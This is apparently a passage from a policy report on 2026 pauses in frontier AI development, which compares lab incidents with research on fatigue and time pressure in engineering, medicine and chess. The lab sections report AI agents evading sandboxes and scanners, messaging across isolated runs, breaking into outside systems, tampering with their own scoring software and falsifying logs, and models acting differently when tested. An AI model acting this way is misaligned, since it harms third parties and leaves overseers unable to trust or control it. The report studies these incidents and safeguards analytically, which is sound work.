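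Two other studies suggest that careful review of AI-written code takes more effort per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to adoption. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a company, StrongDM, that tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

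A pause helps overloaded reviewers catch up only if less new work arrives during it. Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab's older models could keep writing code for the next system while the newest one was on hold, so the queue of work to review could keep growing.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish two figures, which would replace much of this guesswork. "Time to build" is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review specified in advance. The review has to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do and what remains unexplained.

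The authors avoid the phrase "time to understand" because nobody may ever fully understand a frontier model, so a review with that aim might never end. A review based on a list of tests and questions ends when the team has worked through the list, even if nobody knows the answers to some of the questions. Setting the list in advance prevents the developer from declaring the review complete because the launch date has arrived, and critics from adding questions forever. The authors compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down beforehand what will count as success. They accept that a review can finish on time and still reach the wrong conclusion.

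Heron, the invented model from the first section, took 159 days to build, from 1 February to 10 July. Suppose an independent team starts its review on 16 June and finishes the agreed list of checks on 26 July, so the time to check is 40 days. If the developer has promised to complete the review before release, the launch moves from 15 July to 26 July.

The review should also come before the model starts work on its successor. Heron starts that work on 16 June, the day the review begins. If the team discovers on 20 July that Heron hides errors in the code it writes, Heron will already have been writing the successor's code for 34 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for this kind of backlog, in which the developer has moved on to the next generation before anyone has properly assessed important problems in the last one. They consider review debt more informative than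 the ratio between the two figures, because checking a model need not take less time than building it.

METR's four weeks with GPT-5 before release were the time it had access to the model, whereas the "time to check" proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would be how long a specified review needed. If a laboratory allows five days and the evaluators deliver whatever they can finish, the review will look quick. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let the review team work without a deadline from the laboratory and would publish unanswered questions and dissent beside the figures.

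The figures would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could start the building clock late, or agree to a list so narrow that the review was bound to finish early. The paper proposes that an outside supervisor keep both clocks, retain the original logs and publish any change to the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer could supply the figures itself, provided that it published its definitions and disclosed that it had kept the clocks.

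### From May to July

OpenAI's engineers saw the first signs of the agent incident in May 2026 but understood them only after the July audit, about two months later. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the details from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. Over that period, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests acted with no human directing the individual steps. They evaded network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that the company had meant to keep separate, and then broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's.

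OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. In July, agents also altered the software that scored them and falsified records of their activity.

The delay might have come from a lack of time, attention or authority, and each would have left different evidence. If engineers lacked time, there should be an unfinished investigation that they kept putting off for more urgent work. If they lacked attention, somebody probably looked at the traffic, took it for a minor fault and moved on. If they lacked authority, a manager would have refused or ignored a request to stop the runs.

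The account best fits a lack of attention, since engineers saw the signs but did not recognise what they meant. Two months is also much longer than most of the testing windows described above, although the engineers may have had few free hours then. OpenAI's decision to rebuild the service shows that somebody there could interrupt the agents, but not that an engineer with only a suspicion in May could have done so.

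Anthropic's experience also suggests that the problem was a lack of attention. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evidence was already in those records, and the company found it once it knew what to look for.

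Choosing between the explanations would require details missing from the account: how many alerts the engineers were handling in May, what they thought the traffic was, whom they told and how many hours they had been working. Traffic that seems an obvious warning in hindsight may have looked like one of thousands of harmless irregularities at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that laboratories record how long they take to adequately assess an important signal after it appears, which would at least show whether two months is unusual.

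The incident doesn't show whether a pause would have shortened the delay, because OpenAI's own pauses came after the audit. A 14-day pause in May could have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate the traffic. If the engineers had instead spent those two weeks preparing the next training run, they would probably have understood the traffic no better.

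## What happened when laboratories paused in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back some training, internal use or releases in 2026. In most cases, a model had done something alarming or performed badly in a test. Anthropic's delay of its next model's pretraining is the clearest example of a company choosing to pause without being pressured to.

### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI's narrowest pause affected a single model. In July, the company said it had suspended internal use of a "long-horizon" model, built to keep working on a task for a long time. OpenAI explained that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for a way out. It did so in an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model. On another occasion, according to IT Brief UK, the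 model took steps to get past a scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that this was their purpose.

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a series of permitted steps that add up to an escape. OpenAI therefore built monitoring that follows a whole session and can pause it. It also wrote new tests based on the incidents and changed the model's training, because the model retained instructions less reliably during long tasks. It then restored limited access.

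The attack on Hugging Face led to much broader pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then examined each type of job before letting it resume.

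On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which gave it another reason to slow down. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the information about the delay.

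On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two more pauses. It had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

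OpenAI used the time to put stronger barriers around jobs that run model-written code, and to separate risky jobs from the internet so that one breach would not be enough to get out. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered internal deployments and frontier RL runs but not every job in which a model used tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

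Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. This time the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian-language report, also describes other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

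In an essay published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had stopped to do safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October. The pause lasted between about six and eleven days, since the Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September.

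Before restarting, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about it.

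Over the summer, Anthropic had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before the post, the company had disclosed break-ins by its Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests. Models tried, for example, to set up false identities online and to slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the 19 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behind two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

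### Releases held back

On 28 September, while most of its advanced training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

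OpenAI told the newspaper that the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. The company hoped to run more RL on the same base model (the model produced by pretraining) and use the results in later GPT-6 models, so it kept most of its investment when it abandoned this version. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model.

Anthropic held back a model for much longer. According to Tech Trenches, the hostile blog, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld Mythos between February and June. The blog also says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model and called it too dangerous for the public.

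In November Anthropic disclosed another hold on the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes this to inadequate safeguards against misuse. Tech Trenches reports that the hold will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

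The hold on releases was not complete. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic continued to update Mythos and Fable, its most capable product lines. It released version 5.2 of both on 9 November. A company can truthfully announce a pause on new models and still give its customers better ones through updates.

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse family. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay in September and attributed it to safety and security concerns, but saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in the test, which the startup Irregular was running.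 It is unclear whether the break-in contributed to the delay.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training a more capable model, particularly for alignment and for protecting the weights from theft. Amodei emphasised that the company was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

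Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is probably the best evidence that the delay had practical consequences, because people who would otherwise have been making the next model more capable were doing other work.

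Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and started replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, much of it written with Claude's help. Before adopting important new training methods, it plans to assess whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models.

Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are now discovering across the industry. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were. Eighteen thousand outdated software packages might matter less than one fault that let an intruder copy the weights. Automated tools can also search for faults while training continues, so Anthropic might have found many of the same issues without a delay. The delay gave it time to fix them before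 a more valuable model existed to steal.

Some capability research continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller experiments were still running and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. If researchers have better training methods by January, the six-week pause will delay progress by less than six weeks.

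### How long the pauses lasted

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length announced | Actual length | Rule for resuming | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Attempts to get around a sandbox and a scanner | Internal use | Unclear | Unclear | New safeguards, then limited access | Monitoring of whole sessions, new tests, changed training |
| OpenAI, tool use in research, July | Hugging Face attack | Frontier models running code or using internet tools | None | Varied by job | Each job had to meet new security rules | Stronger isolation |
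| OpenAI, RL on models for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber ability | RL on the latest models for release | Reported afterwards | Two weeks | OpenAI's own standards | Security work, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | Same as above | One planned run | Open | At least 10 days, ending 28 August | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Smaller runs and evaluations |
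| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Open | About 6 to 11 days, ending 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | AI agents attacked the defences; fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised steps in tests | Release | Cancelled | No release | None for this version | Further RL planned on the base model |
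| Anthropic, Mythos | Judged too dangerous for the public | Release | Unclear | February to June | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer halts | Probably the break-ins disclosed in July | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Unclear | Several weeks for the RL environments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, next model | None; planned | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Still running in December | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Staff moved, restricted clusters, 18,000 fixes |
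| Anthropic, new models | Weak safeguards against misuse | General release | Open | Still running in December | Better detection of misuse | Work on misuse detection |
| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | Release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these pauses clearly had an end date set in advance. OpenAI's two-week halt comes closest, but the company described it in the past tense, so it may have chosen the length beforehand or simply stopped until the work was done. The January date for Anthropic's pretraining is only a minimum.

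Most of the other pauses depended on a condition that the company set itself, and the company also judged whether it had met that condition. OpenAI's requirements for individual research jobs were fairly concrete, since a job either runs in an isolated environment or does not. Anthropic's condition, that the company be satisfied with its own progress on safety and security, is much vaguer. Outsiders cannot use it to predict when the company will start, or to tell afterwards whether it started too early.

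A company can also drop the commitment altogether. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, as Axios noted when OpenAI slowed work on Astra. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have decided against its later delay without breaking a promise.

The planned delay was longer than most pauses that followed incidents, possibly because its purpose was different. After an incident, a company can restart once it has fixed a specific flaw, whereas Anthropic wanted to raise its general standard of security. Delaying a run that has not begun is also easier to organise than stopping dozens of jobs already under way. There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations.

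### Did a pause change a later decision?

Companies changed how they worked after several of the pauses. The long-horizon model returned with limited access and a different monitoring system. OpenAI's September pause ended with the models cut off from the internet. In a post on 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any RL run that it expects to increase capabilities significantly. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that older safety frameworks focused too much on finished models. Writing safety cases may be the most lasting change of the year, because the practice applies to future runs even when nothing has gone wrong.

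It is much harder to find a training run or release that a company abandoned because of what it learned during a pause. OpenAI went ahead with its largest RL run, and six days later it began releasing Astra. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes Altman as saying in August, "We still expect to ship great new models soon; this impacts further-out releases."

OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Extra days would not have helped much without a better way to test it. OpenAI did limit Astra's full cyber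 capabilities to a small group of testers, but it may have done so even without a pause because of the model's Critical rating.

In the clearest reversal, OpenAI cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in internal tests, which companies run before releases even without a pause. The September pause was under way at the time and may have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious or given staff more time to examine the results. No published evidence supports either possibility, and OpenAI has said that the pause did not cover this model.

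The September incident also raises doubts about how much the August pause achieved. OpenAI had announced controls meant to prevent a single breach from giving a model unauthorised internet access. About a month later, and 23 days after the largest run restarted, a configuration error gave a research model limited unauthorised access. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it was still introducing the controls, so the pause may have ended before they were all in place. But the new monitoring may have helped the company notice and contain the problem. Two weeks was not long enough to find every important flaw, and a few days of attacks by AI agents in September uncovered more.

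Even when a company fixed something during a pause, the fix may have been due to the incident rather than the pause. A laboratory whose agents have just broken into another company has strong reasons to improve its security whether or not it stops training. The pause itself would have helped if the work required idle systems, or if engineers would otherwise have prioritized the next run. OpenAI's migration probably meets both conditions. Many Astra jobs could not restart until staff had moved them to safer environments, so the researchers who wanted to run them had a reason to finish the move.

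A pause also prevents attacks by any agents it shuts down, even if it doesn't lead anyone to make a better decision. This benefit justifies an immediate halt after an escape, but it gives little guidance on how long to wait before a planned training run, when no dangerous activity is under way.

Anthropic's delay could provide a clearer test, because no incident prompted it and the company has said what it wants to improve. The delay could change whether Anthropic begins pretraining in January. If Anthropic extends the delay and names the unfinished work, that would be good evidence that it treated its own condition as binding. If it starts on time, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met its standard or lowered it, unless it publishes what it required.

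### Who can confirm the pauses?

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But it also cites evidence that partly supports Anthropic's account. In its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. The company could face legal penalties for a false statement there, and the blogger accepts that it moved something in its schedule.

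The prospectus gave protecting the weights from theft as the reason, while Amodei's essay a month later also mentioned alignment. The work may have expanded in between, or the company may have emphasised different parts of it to investors and to the public.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, ran a pilot external review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also waited 22 days after resuming training to announce that its September pause had ended.

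The public record probably leaves out pauses that companies never announced and staff requests for pauses that managers refused. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A decision about whether to pause after such an incident can also stay private for months.

None of the cases has a proper comparison. Estimating the effect of OpenAI's two-week halt would require a similar laboratory that suffered a similar attack and kept training, with the same measurements of what each found and fixed. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all had models break into outside systems in 2026, so a rough comparison may be possible. The companies would have to publish when they learned of each break-in, what they stopped, when they restarted and how many serious flaws they found before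 and after.

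## Do fatigue and time pressure make expert decisions worse?

Evidence that rest and extra time improve decisions has to come from outside AI labs. Researchers have looked for it in studies of engineers, soldiers, doctors, chess players and judges.

### The Challenger launch

People who write about fatigue often cite the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. After a very cold night, rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one booster rocket, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, investigated both the hardware and the decision to launch.

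The day before the Challenger disaster, NASA called off the shuttle's launch at 12:36 p.m. because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the forecast was for cold weather. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., the company advised NASA to wait until the O-rings had reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this, and one reportedly said he was "appalled". Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. About half an hour later, after a senior manager had asked the vice president for engineering to put on his "management hat", the company recommended launching.

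The Commission's staff interviewed participants at two NASA centres to reconstruct their previous five days. Because of the cancelled launch, some key managers had slept very little the night before the call, or had got up very early and been on duty for a very long time. An appendix to the report suggests that this may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the call. The Commission itself avoided any specific conclusion about how work schedules affected the managers' judgement. Its staff did not interview the Thiokol staff in Utah, so nobody can compare the sleep of the managers who wanted to launch with that of the engineers who objected.

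In its main findings, the Commission put more weight on who knew about the problems than on fatigue. NASA had restricted launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but the manager responsible for the boosters had waived the restriction six times in a row, and his superiors did not know about it. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to please a major customer. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, which surprised the Commission. More sleep might have made the managers on the call more receptive, but officials who were not on the call would still not have heard the objections.

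The evidence about the schedule is more concrete than the evidence about sleep. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found O-ring erosion in that mission's boosters. The Commission concluded that, with flights so close together, NASA's rules did not ensure that anyone dealt with serious problems from one flight before launching the next. It recommended a list of inspections to complete before another launch.

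If a gap between flights had been compulsory, the reviewers would have seen the new damage. It might not have changed the decision, because the booster managers already knew about O-ring erosion and thought the seals had enough margin. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for this launch, although Congress and the White House had for years wanted a reliable flight schedule at a competitive price.

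Fatigue was more directly involved in an error at the launch site three weeks before the disaster. Less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off, console operators misread error messages and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from its fuel tank. They were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row. The lost oxygen made an engine inlet too cold, which stopped the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off, and nobody realised what had happened until then. The contractor's investigators named fatigue as a major cause, alongside a badly designed display, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff.

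Over about four months, employees of two contractors at the launch site exceeded their companies' 20-hour limit on weekly overtime almost 3,000 times, and one electrician worked 50 night shifts in a row. The Commission still concluded that work at the site did not contribute to the loss of Challenger.

### What a night without sleep does to judgement

Experiments can separate the effects of sleep loss from those of other problems before a launch. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, reviewed several decades of these experiments and tried to explain why people who have been awake all night do badly on dull tests, such as pressing a button whenever a signal appears, yet often do as well as usual on difficult ones. Performance on intelligence tests, reading comprehension and logical problems can hold up after 36 hours or more without sleep. The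 usual explanation was that interesting tasks make tired people try harder.

Harrison and Horne accept this for tasks with clear rules but argue that other skills suffer even when people try hard. These include revising a plan, coping with the unexpected, weighing risks, ignoring distractions and explaining a situation to others. In one of their experiments, volunteers played a business game used to train managers, in which they had to promote a product as the market became steadily harder. After 36 hours awake, players kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier and ended up insolvent or close to it, while rested players did well. The tired players performed normally on a written test of critical reasoning, so they could still understand the information but could not use it to change their strategy.

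In another of their experiments, volunteers drew 120 cards from four packs, some of which offered large rewards but larger losses. Rested volunteers learned to avoid the losing packs. Sleep-deprived volunteers kept choosing them, deliberately rather than at random.

Other research in the review is relevant to meetings like Thiokol's. In a simulated artillery operation lasting up to 80 hours, soldiers began to lose track of critical tasks and stopped updating their maps at around 36 hours. In another experiment, sleep-deprived witnesses were more open to leading remarks and more willing to change their account after somebody criticised it. If the same applied to safety reviewers, a tired one might give in too easily when a manager pushed back.

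Harrison and Horne point out that few studies use realistic decisions, partly because good answers are hard to define. Their two most striking examples also come from their own laboratory.

Newer work supports part of their account. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game. The students shifted towards riskier bets, often after only 15 or 20 hours awake. They could still learn from good results but became worse at learning from bad ones, which are the ones that matter when a team is deciding whether to stop a launch. The study compared the students with their own earlier play, so practice or boredom could explain some of the change.

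However, *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* found that people who had gone without sleep were no more willing than usual to accept risk, ambiguity or losses, and took no less time to decide. When choosing between possible gains, they relied less on the information needed to find the best option and more on information that identified an acceptable one. It therefore seems safer to say that sleep loss changes how people use information than that it makes them reckless.

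Most of these experiments keep people awake for at least one whole night. That is closer to the worst nights before a launch than to a 72-hour week, which leaves enough time to sleep every night. Studies of milder sleep loss would be more relevant, but fewer exist. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a research survey, describes one study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night, but notes that there is little research on ethical decisions.

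Recovery may also take longer than a nap. According to *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, a short sleep after a long period awake only partly reverses the changes in decision-making.

### Four hospital trials

Hospitals offer a harder test because trained people make real decisions there and mistakes have consequences. Researchers can also assign work schedules at random.

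*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two work schedules for interns, doctors in their first year of training, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns worked a shift of at least 24 hours every third night and were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week. The new schedule limited them to about 16 hours in a row and at most 63 hours a week. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new one in the other, in random order. Physicians observed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours, and two other physicians, who did not know which schedule applied, classified each suspected error.

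Interns on the traditional schedule made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day), compared with 100.1 on the shorter schedule. The largest difference was in diagnosis, where they made 24 serious errors on the traditional schedule and 3 on the shorter one. Interns on the shorter schedule worked nearly 20 fewer hours a week and slept almost an hour more a day.

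The drop in errors did not clearly reduce harm to patients. Colleagues caught more than half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. Across the two units, the rate of preventable injuries was almost identical on both schedules, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. The observers who first recorded the errors also knew which schedule they were watching, and this could have influenced what they noticed.

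The new schedule also needed four interns instead of three. Landrigan and colleagues warned that shorter hours elsewhere could backfire. If a hospital cuts shifts without hiring anyone, each doctor must look after more patients or hand them over more often, and both can cause errors.

Two much larger trials then tested the shift limits that American regulators had introduced. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2016) reports the FIRST trial, in which 117 surgical training programmes either followed the standard limits or could waive the rules on shift length and time off between shifts. Among almost 139,000 patients, 9.1% of those in the flexible programmes and 9.0% of those in the standard ones died or had a serious complication.

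The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% the year before to 12.5% in the flexible programmes, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to consider the flexible rules acceptable if they could rule out a disadvantage of a full percentage point, and they narrowly did, with an upper limit of 0.93 points. iCOMPARE's finding of little difference is therefore compatible with almost one extra death per 100 patients, as well as with none.

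In 2020 Landrigan and a larger group published the ROSTERS trial, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. It tested the Boston idea in six children's intensive care units across the United States and found the opposite result. Residents (doctors in training) made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the longer ones. With the shorter shifts, errors rose in three units, stayed about the same in two and fell in one.

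| Trial | What it measured | Longer or flexible shifts | Shorter shifts | Staffing and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues, 2004 | Interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 | An extra intern on the shorter schedule |
| FIRST, 2016 | Deaths or serious complications | 9.1% | 9.0% | The same 80-hour weekly limit for both |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | Deaths within 30 days | 12.5% | 12.2% | The same 80-hour weekly limit for both |
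| ROSTERS, 2020 | Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 | 8.8 patients per resident on shorter shifts, 6.7 on longer ones |

The trials had different results partly because they changed different things. The 2004 trial gave interns much more rest. FIRST and iCOMPARE kept the same weekly limit in both groups and varied only how programmes could arrange the hours. A companion study to iCOMPARE found that interns slept about 6.9 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.0 under the standard ones. A difference that small could hardly produce a visible difference in deaths, so iCOMPARE provides little evidence about the effects of serious exhaustion.

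They also measured different outcomes. An intern's mistake affects the death rate only if no nurse, pharmacist or senior doctor catches it and the patient cannot withstand it. A schedule can therefore cause more mistakes without detectably raising the death rate, particularly in a hospital with good checks.

Workload is the most likely reason that Boston and ROSTERS found opposite results. Boston paid for a fourth intern, while in ROSTERS each doctor on the shorter shifts looked after about 30% more patients. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. This adjustment is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the hospitals also differed in other ways. Even with the adjustment, ROSTERS provides no evidence that shorter shifts would have helped if staffing had been equal.

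For an AI laboratory, the trials suggest that rest helps when someone also handles the work. A pause has one advantage over shorter shifts, because if all work on a model stops, the same people return to it and nobody has to take over a half-understood problem. But if new code and test results keep arriving while half the team is on holiday, the other half has more work per person, as the ROSTERS residents did.

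### Does more thinking time help?

A rested expert may still need time to think, though some psychologists have doubted this because experienced people often recognise a good option at once and can talk themselves out of it if they keep deliberating.

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) asked chess players to think aloud as they looked for the best move in a set of positions. The researchers then used a strong chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the one the player chose after a few more minutes. Experts' first moves were already good, but the final choice was better on average for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems.

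Evidence from professional chess is similar. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters blundered roughly a third more often in rapid games than in games that lasted several hours. Blunders were rare in both, at well under one move in a hundred, so the best players lost only a little of their skill under time pressure.

Chess suits this kind of research because every position in these tests has a best move and the player can see the whole board. Extra minutes let the player calculate further from the same information. A team deciding whether to release a frontier model often lacks some of the information it needs, so the chess results support setting aside time only to work through the evidence it already has.

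A pause might also help by letting people put the problem out of their minds and return to it fresh. In 2006 a group led by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that people made better complex choices, such as between cars with many features, after a few minutes distracted by a puzzle than after a few minutes thinking about the choice. The group proposed that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. Dozens of later experiments had mixed results.

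In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues combined the earlier studies and ran a new one with 399 people, under the conditions most likely to show a benefit from distraction. They found no benefit. The earlier studies that had found one were mainly small, and chance can easily produce a large difference in a small study. This result covers only a few minutes of distraction, so it does not rule out a benefit from a night's sleep or a week away. But the research into unconscious thought does not support the claim that a release decision will improve while nobody is working on it.

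### The hungry judges

The best-known study of tired decision-makers, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), is also one of the least reliable. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges took two meal breaks a day. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner in jail.

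If this finding were correct, whether a judge had recently eaten could affect a prisoner's outcome more than the facts of the case. The size of the effect should have raised suspicion, because hardly anything in psychology changes decisions so much.

In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) attributed the pattern to the order of the cases, which was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners are much less likely to get parole, whatever the time of day. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

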